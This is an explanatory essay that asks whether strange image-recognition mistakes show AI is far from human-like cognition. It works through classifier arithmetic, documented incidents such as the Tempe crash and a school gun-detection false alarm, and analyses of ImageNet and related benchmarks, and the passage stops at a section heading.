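# Image-recognition errors as evidence of how far AI is from human-like cognition

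## The argument from recognition mistakes, and how image recognition works

Image recognition is the task of getting a computer program to name what a picture shows. Programs do this when they sort photo collections, identify flowers or steer cars, and some of their mistakes look very odd to a person. Take a clear photograph of a sailing boat, and suppose that a program labels it "tree". (The boat is an invented example, and so are the scores that go with it below.)

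Many people who meet an error like that conclude that the program does not see or think as humans do, and that AI still has a long way to go. Psychologists, an economist and journalists have published versions of this argument. "Human-like cognition" here means recognising and reasoning about objects with the same kinds of cues and knowledge that people use. A program might match people's scores by quite different means, so the argument depends a good deal on how the program gets from the photograph to the label.

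### From pixels to a label

The simplest program that could make the boat mistake is an image classifier. It takes the pixels of a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. It can answer only with labels from that list, such as "boat" or "tree", so it couldn't answer "a boat half hidden by a jetty" unless that phrase were also on the list.

The classifier receives a block of numbers. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of slides from a university computer vision course, uses the example of a colour image measuring 800 by 600 pixels. Each pixel has three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, which makes 1.44 million numbers. None of them means "hull" or "sail". If the photographer steps to the left, all the pixels change, even though the boat is the same.

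A classifier uses arithmetic to turn these numbers into a label. The most basic version multiplies each pixel value by a weight, with a separate set of weights for each label, and adds up the results. The Stanford slides work through an example with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. The products add up to −97.9, and adding a constant of 1.1 gives "cat" a score of −96.8. The weights for "dog" give the same image a score of 437.9, so "dog" beats "cat".

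Working classifiers chain many such steps together in a neural network. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) explains that each "neuron" is a small mathematical function that takes in several numbers and outputs one, and that the neurons are arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. Along the way, the numbers begin to track patterns, called features, that help tell the labels apart. Brown University's *New tool explains how AI ‘sees’ images* (2023) describes software for displaying these features. For the tench, a freshwater fish, they included fins, heads, tails and eyeballs, but also a person's face, which the network had picked up from a bias in its photographs.

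An image's representation is the set of numbers inside a model that stand for the image and on which the model's answer depends. Lampinen and Greff (2025) describe a representation as a point in a space with many dimensions in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. Two photographs of sheep lie close together in that space, while a sheep lies far from a cake. The argument from mistakes is essentially a claim about which images lie close together.

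The last step turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the boat photograph gets a score of 2.1 for "boat" and 2.6 for "tree", and that only these two labels compete. The usual formula, softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

- boat: e^2.1 ≈ 8.17, and 8.17 / (8.17 + 13.46) ≈ 38%
- tree: e^2.6 ≈ 13.46, and 13.46 / (8.17 + 13.46) ≈ 62%

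The program prints "tree". Anyone who sees only that label will miss that "boat" came a fairly close second. The 62% also depends on which other labels are available. Adding a third label, "dock", with a score of 2.4 lowers "tree" to about 41%, even though the scores for "boat" and "tree" stay the same.

### Where the weights come from

An image classifier learns its weights from training data, a large collection of correctly labeled images, rather than having them written by hand. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm compares the network's output with the true label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this over the whole collection many times.

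Stanford CS231n gives a worked example of a strange mistake, in which a classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a car. The photograph gets scores of 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog", which softmax converts into probabilities of 13%, 87% and roughly zero. The penalty for this image is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, −log(0.13), or 2.04. If "cat" had received 100%, the penalty would have been zero.

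Only the probability of the correct label enters that formula, so the penalty would have been the same if the other 87% had gone to "frog". The penalty is no larger for a bizarre error than for an ordinary one, as long as the classifier gives the correct label the same probability. It doesn't reflect the fact that cats have more in common with frogs than with cars, though the classifier may still learn this from the images.

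Researchers measure how well training has worked with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers on which they can score and compare systems. CIFAR-10, a small benchmark that the Stanford course uses, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The test images are new to the classifier but of the same sort as the training images. Images from outside the benchmark may differ more. For example, a classifier whose training images showed boats only on water in daylight may be given a picture of a boat on a trailer in a wood at dusk. A difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on is called a distribution shift, and a high benchmark score is a poor guide to how well the model will perform after one.

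### Models that answer in words

Today's chat assistants use a different kind of system, a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. A common kind of encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a "visual token". According to OpenAI's developer guide, its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image needs 1,024 patches. The language model then takes in these tokens along with the words of the user's question.

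*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it selects the most probable next token from its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the tokens it has already produced. The model has no fixed list of objects to choose from, so "tree" is one candidate among all the entries in the vocabulary. A differently worded question can lead to a different answer about the same photograph.

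This makes a mistake harder to interpret. When a plain classifier calls a boat a tree, the fault lies somewhere on the single path from pixels to scores. In a vision-language model, the encoder might represent the boat well and the language model might fail to use that representation. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, which is that the standard training target, predicting the next token, provides no incentive to preserve the image content that the visual tokens held at the start. So a chat assistant's answer of "tree" does not by itself establish that its encoder represents boats as similar to trees.

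### The argument in steps

With this vocabulary, the reasoning that people apply to the boat photograph comes out roughly as follows.

1. A person with a clear view of this boat would not call it a tree.
2. The mistakes a system makes reveal how it represents objects. One that calls a boat a tree must represent boats differently from the way people do.
3. Human-like cognition needs human-like representations.
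4. So the system is far from human-like cognition.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which has serious defenders. The psychologist Arryn Robbins, writing with Eben Daggett and Michael Hout in *AI's vision problem*, puts it in almost the same words, "The kinds of mistakes an AI makes reveal how it organizes visual information." Researchers at Princeton relied on the same idea to study human vision. Princeton University's *To See Like a Human* reports that they wanted a classifier that would confuse a blurry deer with a horse, as people do, rather than a perfect one, because a machine that shared human errors might teach them how humans see. If shared errors are evidence that a machine represents images as people do, it is natural to treat errors people wouldn't make as evidence that it represents them differently.

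For the third step, Robbins gives the example of a coffee mug. People treat a mug as similar to a glass of water, though the two look different, because both are for drinking. When they pack a moving box, size and shape matter more. A person's representation of the mug thus includes what it is for and can be reorganised to suit the task. A classifier that has learned only which patterns lead to the label "mug" need not have any of this. Whether human-like cognition must be organised this way is partly a matter of definition. The definition used here requires the same kinds of cues and knowledge that people use, so the third step is close to true by definition.

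The first three steps, if they hold, show a difference, but they do not support the word "far" in the fourth. Supporting that word would require some measure of how large the difference is and how often it matters, which a single photograph cannot provide.

Another version of the argument concerns vision-language models, and relies on the tasks they fail even though they can name objects correctly. University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes models that recognise real-world objects but struggle with seemingly simpler tasks, such as identifying geometric shapes. Storrs, one of the researchers, notes that there are case reports of people with similar difficulties, but calls it "an incredibly rare pattern of deficits in a human".

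### Why a strange mistake seems to tell more than a common one

Two classifiers can each be wrong 10% of the time but make very different mistakes. Robbins gives the example of a photograph of a hairless Sphynx cat. A system that relies more on shape, as people do, might mistake it for a tiger, another mammal of similar build. The essay claims that many actual systems would choose an elephant, presumably because of the bare grey skin. The tiger error is compatible with the system having learned something about the shape of cats, whereas the elephant error suggests that it used surface texture and little else. Because an error rate counts both mistakes the same, people who want to know how a system recognises things pay close attention to the odd cases.

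Engineers also have a practical reason to care which mistakes a network makes. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that misidentifies a pedestrian. The car will probably still respond sensibly if it mistakes the person for a cyclist, but it may not if it mistakes the person for a fallen branch.

Researchers usually measure how bad a mistake is by its severity. They arrange labels in a hierarchy, in which maple and oak both fall under "tree", and record how far up the first category shared by the true and predicted labels is. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) shows that average severity can be misleading because it counts only the mistakes. Suppose model A makes a single mistake, calling a maple a rocket, while model B gets every image wrong but only slightly, such as by calling a maple an oak. Model B gets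 the better severity score. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) also describes a "delicate balance" between accuracy and severity when researchers try to train for both.

Model A is a useful comparison when a strange error spreads online. Mistaking a maple for a rocket is good evidence that something in model A differs from human vision, but model A could still be the best classifier anyone has built.

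Deciding which errors are strange also takes some judgement. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes a manual review of the remaining mistakes on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. A model had labelled one image of dough "jigsaw puzzle", which the reviewers classed as a major mistake. Other mistakes were borderline because the label definitions were imprecise or the image was ambiguous, and the reviewers acknowledge that judgements of similarity are subjective.

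### What people have concluded from such mistakes

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, may have given the shortest statement of the argument. He told Smithsonian magazine, for its article *Computers Are Getting Much Better at Image Recognition*, that human vision does strange things too, "but never is a cat mistaken as guacamole". He states only the first step and leaves the listener to infer the rest. A classifier did make that mistake in 2017, but on a photograph to which a group of MIT students had added a faint pattern of noise, invisible to people, to produce a wrong answer. The remark holds as a comparison between people and that classifier, but it is weak evidence of how often cats are mistaken for guacamole in unaltered photographs.

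Gary Smith, an economist, goes much further, based on a simple drawing of a wagon. The drawing shows a box with wheels, a handle and the words "Red Devil" on the side. In Mind Matters' *Artificial Unintelligence*, he reports that one neural network classified it as a business with 98% confidence, perhaps because the lettering resembled a shop sign. Another program labeled it "badminton racket". Smith then tried CLIP, a network released by OpenAI in 2021 that scores an image against labels the user types in. It gave 42% each to "sign" and "goalposts", 9% to "badminton racket" and 8% to "wagon". When he respelled "goalposts" as two words, that label rose to 80% and "wagon" fell to 3%.

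Smith takes CLIP's attraction to the two goalpost labels as convincing evidence that the program only matches pixel patterns. The jump cannot show that, because only the text changed and the pixels stayed the same. The drop for "wagon" also follows from the softmax arithmetic. "Sign" scored about five times as high as "wagon" both before and after the respelling, so "wagon" lost share only because a rival label gained. Smith's other experiment is much better evidence about vision, because recolouring the drawing changed the figure for "wagon" far more than it should for anyone who understands what a wagon is. The figure was 8% for a white wagon, 77% for a red one, 40% for a green one and 7% for one with red and white stripes.

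These are old systems, and the results belong to them. In 2026 OpenAI's guide presents its current models as suitable for describing images and answering questions about the objects in them. Its list of weak points includes rotated pictures, precise spatial location and exact counts, along with a general warning that descriptions may be wrong. Naming an everyday object in a plain drawing has no entry of its own. (A company's list of its product's faults is not a test, of course.)

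Smith concludes from the wagon that even the most advanced programs "are artificial and not intelligent". Other writers have drawn similarly broad conclusions from a single study of oddly textured pictures. The blog post *New Research Highlights The Long Road Still Ahead For AI* takes the study to show "just how far there still is to go". The Outline's *Why AIs aren’t as smart as you think* says that the ability to recognise an unusual teapot makes any human "vastly better" than the best recognition systems.

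At least three claims are mixed up here, and they need different evidence.

**The system sees differently.** This claim is about representations and cues, and strange errors bear on it directly. It is independent of how well the system performs, since a poor model of human vision can be an excellent tool. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) note that neural networks' success at computer vision has led people to suggest that they are also good models of human vision, and insist on distinguishing a statistical tool from a model of the mind.

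Showing that an image-recognition system is less capable than people overall requires results from many tasks, with people doing the same tasks under the same conditions, rather than one memorable error. Lampinen and Greff mention that a system able to identify hundreds of makes and models of car might still miss that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal. Most people would notice the similarity but could not identify so many cars, and it is not obvious whether the person or the system is more capable.

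**The system can never catch up.** This claim requires a failure that more data, larger models or changed training could not remove from systems of the present kind. Readers may well draw that conclusion from the wagon or the guacamole, but the writers mostly don't. Smith says that computers are "a long way" from identifying incongruous images, and The Outline's writer says that AIs lack the relevant ability "so far". Robbins comes close to denying the claim, arguing that AI systems organise what they see differently because their training is so narrow, not because they are machines, and that the mismatch therefore "may be a solvable problem".

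## Mistakes reported from systems in use

The boat labelled "tree" is a made-up example, and Gary Smith devised the wagon test himself. Systems used in cars and schools also make mistakes, and official investigators have examined a few of these closely enough to establish what the sensors detected and what label the system assigned.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

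| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
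| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The system detected the woman in good time but never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Her label also kept changing, and the software discarded its record of an object's movement with every change. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object.

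The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms. The employee, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the impact.

The case is weaker evidence about human-like vision than it first sounds. The labels came from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so they do not show that the system mistook a clear photograph of a woman for a car. She becomes visible in the recordings from the car's forward cameras only about two seconds before the impact, although investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably better than one of those recordings suggests. "Bicycle" is also a fairly reasonable label for someone pushing one.

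The least human part of the episode is probably the forgetting. A driver who couldn't tell whether a shape was a car or a bicycle would still have noticed it moving across the road. But the forgetting followed from a rule in the software, which Uber changed after the crash so that the record of movement survives a new label. The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which was inactive during Uber's tests. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. (Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.)

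### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert software that searches the school's camera images for guns raised an alert. Police officers arrived, pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and found a crisp packet.

People disagree about what set off the alert. The state's Inspector General for Education blamed the movement of Allen's hand rather than the packet, according to The Banner's *IG says no bias found after AI tool said student had a gun*. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way he held it. The company also told The Banner that its monitoring staff had looked at the image and passed it on because it closely resembled a gun. The police showed the image to Allen, who said "It looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert has not released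 the image, citing its privacy policy. If the company is right, trained people made the same mistake as the software, which would make this a poor example of an error no human would make.

People also had a large part in what happened next. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. A spokesperson initially said that the principal hadn't known about the cancellation.

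According to the inspector's report, Omnilert had sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. That percentage covers only alerts, so it leaves out the images that the software correctly ignored and any guns that it missed. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software, and its head of school security reports no false positives. But he also describes phoning parents whose children turned out to be playing with toy weapons, so the number of false positives may depend on how a district defines them.

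Error rates are just as hard to calculate from other cases. Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* describes a false alarm from a different company's system. That company, ZeroEyes, also has human analysts check each alert and has published little about its accuracy. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that Omnilert's system raised no alarm during a shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025. The gun was never in view of the cameras, so the failure is not evidence about the system's ability to recognize guns.

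### A school in a satellite photograph

On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and reportedly killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In November, Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, published a study that tested current vision-language models on satellite photographs of the site. Any errors in the study were made in a test, not in use.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that researchers asked models to mark military targets in public photographs from 2024 and 2025. The photographs showed a wall separating an Iranian school from a neighbouring military compound. The researchers counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell within its outline. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that one of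 the photographs also showed a playground.

Of the 14 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did worst. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* reports that it marked the school in 22 of 32 standard trials (69%), while OpenAI's models never marked it in those trials. The OpenAI result is hard to interpret because a model that refused the task would also not mark the school.

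The 69% is a proper error rate with a known number of trials, but all the trials involved one building, which Vals chose because a real strike had already hit it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model would mistake an ordinary school for a military site. "Military target" also differs from labels like "boat" or "tree" because it depends on who uses a building as well as how it looks from above.

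Human analysts also got this building wrong, failing to recognise changes in the satellite images, according to Albergotti's (2026) sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that one analyst reportedly spotted some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The article also describes heavy reliance on AI tools, but gives no evidence establishing that an AI system chose the target by itself.

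Albergotti wrote in March that AI would be unlikely to make such an error. The Vals result is some evidence against his claim, although he was thinking of systems that could compare old and new images or search the internet.

### The tanks among the trees

In the most famous story of this kind, which is much older, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it sorted the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried it on new photographs, and it did no better than chance. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

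In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the blogger Jeff Kaufman looked for the source of the tank story and found versions that contradict each other. In one from 1992, the tanks were in sunshine and the researchers discovered the failure themselves. That version calls the story a "legend", but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who co-wrote it, repeated the story nearly word for word in a book published the same year without calling it one. A version from 1998 says the story might be apocryphal.

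Kaufman thought somebody had probably made the story up. He later added a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall as a possible source, along with a message from the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who said the story came from him. Fredkin remembered a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on training a network to detect tanks. At the end, he stood up and suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. If he remembered correctly, the story began as an objection from the audience. His account doesn't include a test in which the network failed.

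The story has spread despite lacking a source. One of Kaufman's readers first heard it on a date, from a boyfriend who was explaining his job. It is short and makes the experts look foolish, which Kaufman took as a reason for suspicion. It also illustrates a real fault, since controlled experiments have shown classifiers relying on backgrounds. But it would be just as useful for teaching if no such network had ever existed, so the popularity of an anecdote is a poor guide to how often a mistake happens, or even to whether it happened once.

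### The missing denominator

Well-documented cases are also a selective sample, because newspapers don't report the times a camera saw a crisp packet and raised no alarm. The Kenwood alert, by contrast, has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, which lists articles from several news outlets about the same evening. News reports can't provide an error rate, which is the number of mistakes divided by the number of chances to make one, because they supply only the number of mistakes.

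The second number can be very large. Baltimore County's system uses more than 7,000 cameras. Assuming the software checked only one frame per camera per minute, it would check about ten million images a day. In Tempe, Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. The relevant denominator, though, is the number of times a car met somebody crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk.

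A single mistake on a randomly chosen clear photograph can be strong evidence that a system doesn't have human-like vision. Suppose, using invented rates, that a system with human-like vision gets 1 clear photograph in 10,000 wrong, and that one with very different vision gets 1 in 100 wrong. An app uses one of these systems, but its user doesn't know which. The user picks a clear photograph at random, and the app mislabels it. This mistake is 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100 times as likely from the second system, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that system by 100. A user who started at even odds should now be about 99% sure that the app doesn't have human-like vision.

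Now suppose the user runs a million photographs through the app and posts only the worst mistake. The human-like system would make about 100 mistakes and the other about 10,000, so the user would have a mistake to post either way. The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the error rate and n is the number of photographs. The odds that the app is the second system should change by a factor equal to that system's chance divided by the human-like system's chance.

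| Photographs searched | Chance of an error, human-like system | Chance of an error, other system | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 64 |
| 1,000 | 10% | nearly 100% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1 |

A mislabelled photograph of a boat can be strong evidence or almost worthless, depending on how many other photographs were checked to find it. People who share such pictures rarely give that number and often don't know it, because thousands of other users were also looking for mistakes.

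The table treats all errors alike. Someone who agrees with Jeffrey Bowers that people never mistake a cat for guacamole may object. If a human-like system would never call a boat a tree, one genuine example would show that a system is not human-like, however many photographs were searched to find it. But people get tired and press the wrong key. If they gave an answer that odd once in 100,000 photographs, they would give about ten in a million. So to use a system's worst error as evidence, researchers need to test people on the same photographs and see how often they give equally strange answers.

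One documented case can establish that a failure is possible. The Kenwood alert refutes any claim that a gun detector never raises the alarm over an unarmed pupil, however many correct answers the detector has given.

A case can also show the harm a failure causes. In Tempe, a woman died. At Kenwood, officers detained four teenagers, and CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that students are suing the school district, the police and Omnilert for false arrest and negligence, among other claims. Much of the harm came from the software and procedures people had built around the label. Uber's software discarded its record of the woman's movements and delayed braking, and the police drove to Kenwood over an alert that safety staff had cancelled 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

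## Benchmark scores and what they leave out

Unlike news reports of image-recognition errors, a benchmark shows how many images a program was tested on. The claim that machines recognise objects better than people comes from a score on ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark.

### How ImageNet works

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, sorted by nouns from a dictionary database called WordNet. Its makers picked 1,000 categories for a yearly competition that began in 2010, and most people who mention ImageNet mean this smaller set. The 2012 version has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking progress, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret.

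*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team gathered the photographs. They entered each category's name into several image search engines, along with its synonyms and translations into languages such as Chinese and Dutch. For "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, then looked at each result next to a definition and voted on whether it showed a whippet. A photograph stayed in the collection only if a convincing majority said yes.

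Nobody asked the workers what else was in the picture. A photograph of a whippet lying in front of a television could end up with either label, depending on which search had found it. The competition allowed for this by giving each program five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five highest-scoring labels is the official one, while the top-1 error considers only the highest-scoring label. The invented classifier that gave a boat photograph 62% for "tree" and 38% for "boat" makes a top-1 error but not a top-5 error. A program can therefore have a low top-5 error even if some of its first guesses are very strange.

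According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers ended the classification contest.

### The 2015 claim and the person behind it

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, against a human figure of 5.1%. The four Microsoft researchers combined six networks to get this result, which they called the first published case of a machine surpassing people on this task. They also warned that it "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general", because machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily.

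The 5.1% human error rate comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and let the user choose five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which labels existed, so the team relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 photographs, then got 5.1% of 1,500 wrong. The other practised on 100, then got 12.0% of 258 wrong.

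If the official human figure had come from the second annotator, machines would have passed it by 2014 at the latest, because that year's winner, GoogLeNet, had an error of 6.7%. The comparison favours people, however, if a photograph counts as a human error only when both annotators got it wrong. That happened on 2.4% of the 204 photographs they both labelled, while GoogLeNet got 4.9% of the same photographs wrong.

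The first annotator's error rate is also too imprecise for the comparison that He and colleagues made. An error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 photographs is about 76 mistakes, and the usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about 1.1 percentage points either way. The machine's lead was 0.16 points, or two or three photographs out of 1,500.

Russakovsky and colleagues also examined the mistakes that the first annotator and GoogLeNet made on the same photographs. Their estimates of the main causes are below.

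| Cause of the mistake | Person (about 76 mistakes) | GoogLeNet (about 102 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the label existed | 18 | does not apply |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Object very small or thin | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that distorts the colours | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or shadow | 0 | 6 |

Of the 1,000 labels, 120 are dog breeds, and the organisers added 90 of those in 2012 to test fine distinctions. Someone who mistakes a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier can still see that it is a dog, but the mistake counts as much as calling it a candle. If all confusions between similar breeds and species are excluded, the person made about 48 mistakes (3.2%) and GoogLeNet made about 95 (6.3%).

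The total scores were close, but the errors had different causes. The person mostly erred because they didn't know specialist names, while GoogLeNet mostly had trouble with things people hardly find difficult. The table is much stronger evidence that a 2014 classifier saw differently from a person than the totals are for any claim about which saw better.

### How many of the answers are wrong

A comparison this close also depends on the official labels. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs and found wrong labels on 5, or 0.3%, which is about twice the machine's lead in 2015.

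Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked much more thoroughly in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and arrived at a far higher figure. They relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the photographs show objects from more than one category, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph of a snake was labelled "Saharan horned viper". The team traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", an American species that looks almost the same.

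The 0.3% and the 12% aren't directly comparable. The 2026 team rewrote some category definitions, which changes the correct answers, and it used the validation photographs rather than the test photographs, though the organisers had split the two at random from one pool. The snake suggests another reason the figures differ, which is that checkers who can't tell vipers apart will approve a wrong viper label. Russakovsky and colleagues themselves said that most of the remaining errors were in fine-grained categories like these.

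People's answers are no longer treated as final either. Volkov and colleagues report an earlier trial in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI vision-language model from 2024, disagreed with their trained annotators about difficult photographs. In about half of these disagreements, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

### The same recipe again: ImageNetV2

ImageNet's test photographs came from the same searches and voting as its training photographs, so a classifier might do well on them and badly on other photographs. Several groups have collected new photographs to test this.

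In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) changed the test as little as they could, repeating the original procedure to collect about 10,000 new photographs, called ImageNetV2. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) notes that the photographs in both sets were even uploaded in the same period. Classifiers' accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

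The classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on the new photographs as on the old test, and each extra point on the old test went with more than one extra point on the new one. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the drop in scores, that researchers had spent years tuning their classifiers to the old test. If that were the cause, the classifiers with the best old scores should have lost the most accuracy on the new photographs.

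Another explanation is that the new photographs were harder. The difficulty of the set depends on how strict the voting is, and Recht and colleagues found that they could match the original difficulty only by choosing the pictures that workers considered most obvious. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that the real drop was less than 3.6 points. If that is right, ImageNetV2 is fairly weak evidence that image-recognition models see differently from humans, because most of the lost accuracy came from the choice of photographs.

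### Household objects in odd positions: ObjectNet

Also in 2019, Barbu and colleagues tried to avoid the biases of ordinary photography with a dataset called ObjectNet. People rarely photograph a chair lying on its side on a bed, so a classifier trained on web photographs gets few such examples. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, while the researchers controlled the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) explains.

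ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories. Only 113 of those categories match ImageNet labels, which leaves 18,574 photographs for testing ImageNet classifiers. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports a drop in accuracy of about 40–45% for the best systems of the time. The licence forbids training models on the photographs and requires any copy posted online to keep a red border one pixel wide.

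Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the test was unfair to the classifiers. ImageNet photographs often show a single object, while ObjectNet's show rooms with several, and a classifier gets no credit for naming the lamp when the target is the chair. Borji ran classifiers on the target object alone and recovered around 10–15% of the reported loss. He still agreed with Barbu and colleagues that the classifiers did very badly on the set.

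### Photographs chosen because a model failed: ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested DenseNet-121, a standard classifier, on 7,500 clear, unaltered photographs, and its accuracy was about 2%. Classifiers usually score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories. The researchers estimate that the graduate students who worked on the set would score about 90% on these harder photographs.

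"Natural Adversarial Examples" tested classifiers on 200 categories chosen so that any confusion between them would be glaring, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. Classifiers labelled one series of pictures of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Errors on some of the dragonfly pictures suggested that the models relied too heavily on colour and texture.

The 2% depends on how the photographs got into the set, which is called ImageNet-A. For dragonflies, the process went like this.

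1. The researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs that users of the nature website iNaturalist had labelled as dragonflies.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted the photograph if either version got any crop right, or if it gave "dragonfly" more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925.
3. They limited how often the same confusion could appear, which left 1,452.
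4. They looked through those and kept 80 that were clear and showed only one category.

ResNet-50 scores close to zero on the result because the researchers removed nearly everything it could recognise. A student who resits only the questions that she got wrong will also do badly, and her mark won't show how much of the subject she knows. The discarded photographs tell more about how often the failure happens. About 11% of the dragonfly pictures survived the filter, and some of those were probably poor photographs. (The filter was also generous to ResNet-50, which had ten attempts at each picture.)

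The comparison with people is lopsided for the same reason. The researchers removed photographs that the model could recognise and kept those that looked clear to a person. Someone could build the reverse test from photographs of terriers whose breed ResNet-50 identifies correctly but most people can't. People would score close to zero, and nobody would take that as evidence that they can't recognise dogs.

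DenseNet-121's score is more informative, because that network played no part in selecting the photographs. If two classifiers were each right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the second would still be right on 90% of the photographs that the first got wrong. DenseNet-121 was right on about 2%, so the two networks fail on nearly the same kinds of photographs, most of which people recognize easily. ImageNet-A is good evidence that classifiers of 2019 used different cues from people, but it doesn't measure how often those cues led to errors.

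### How long people need to look

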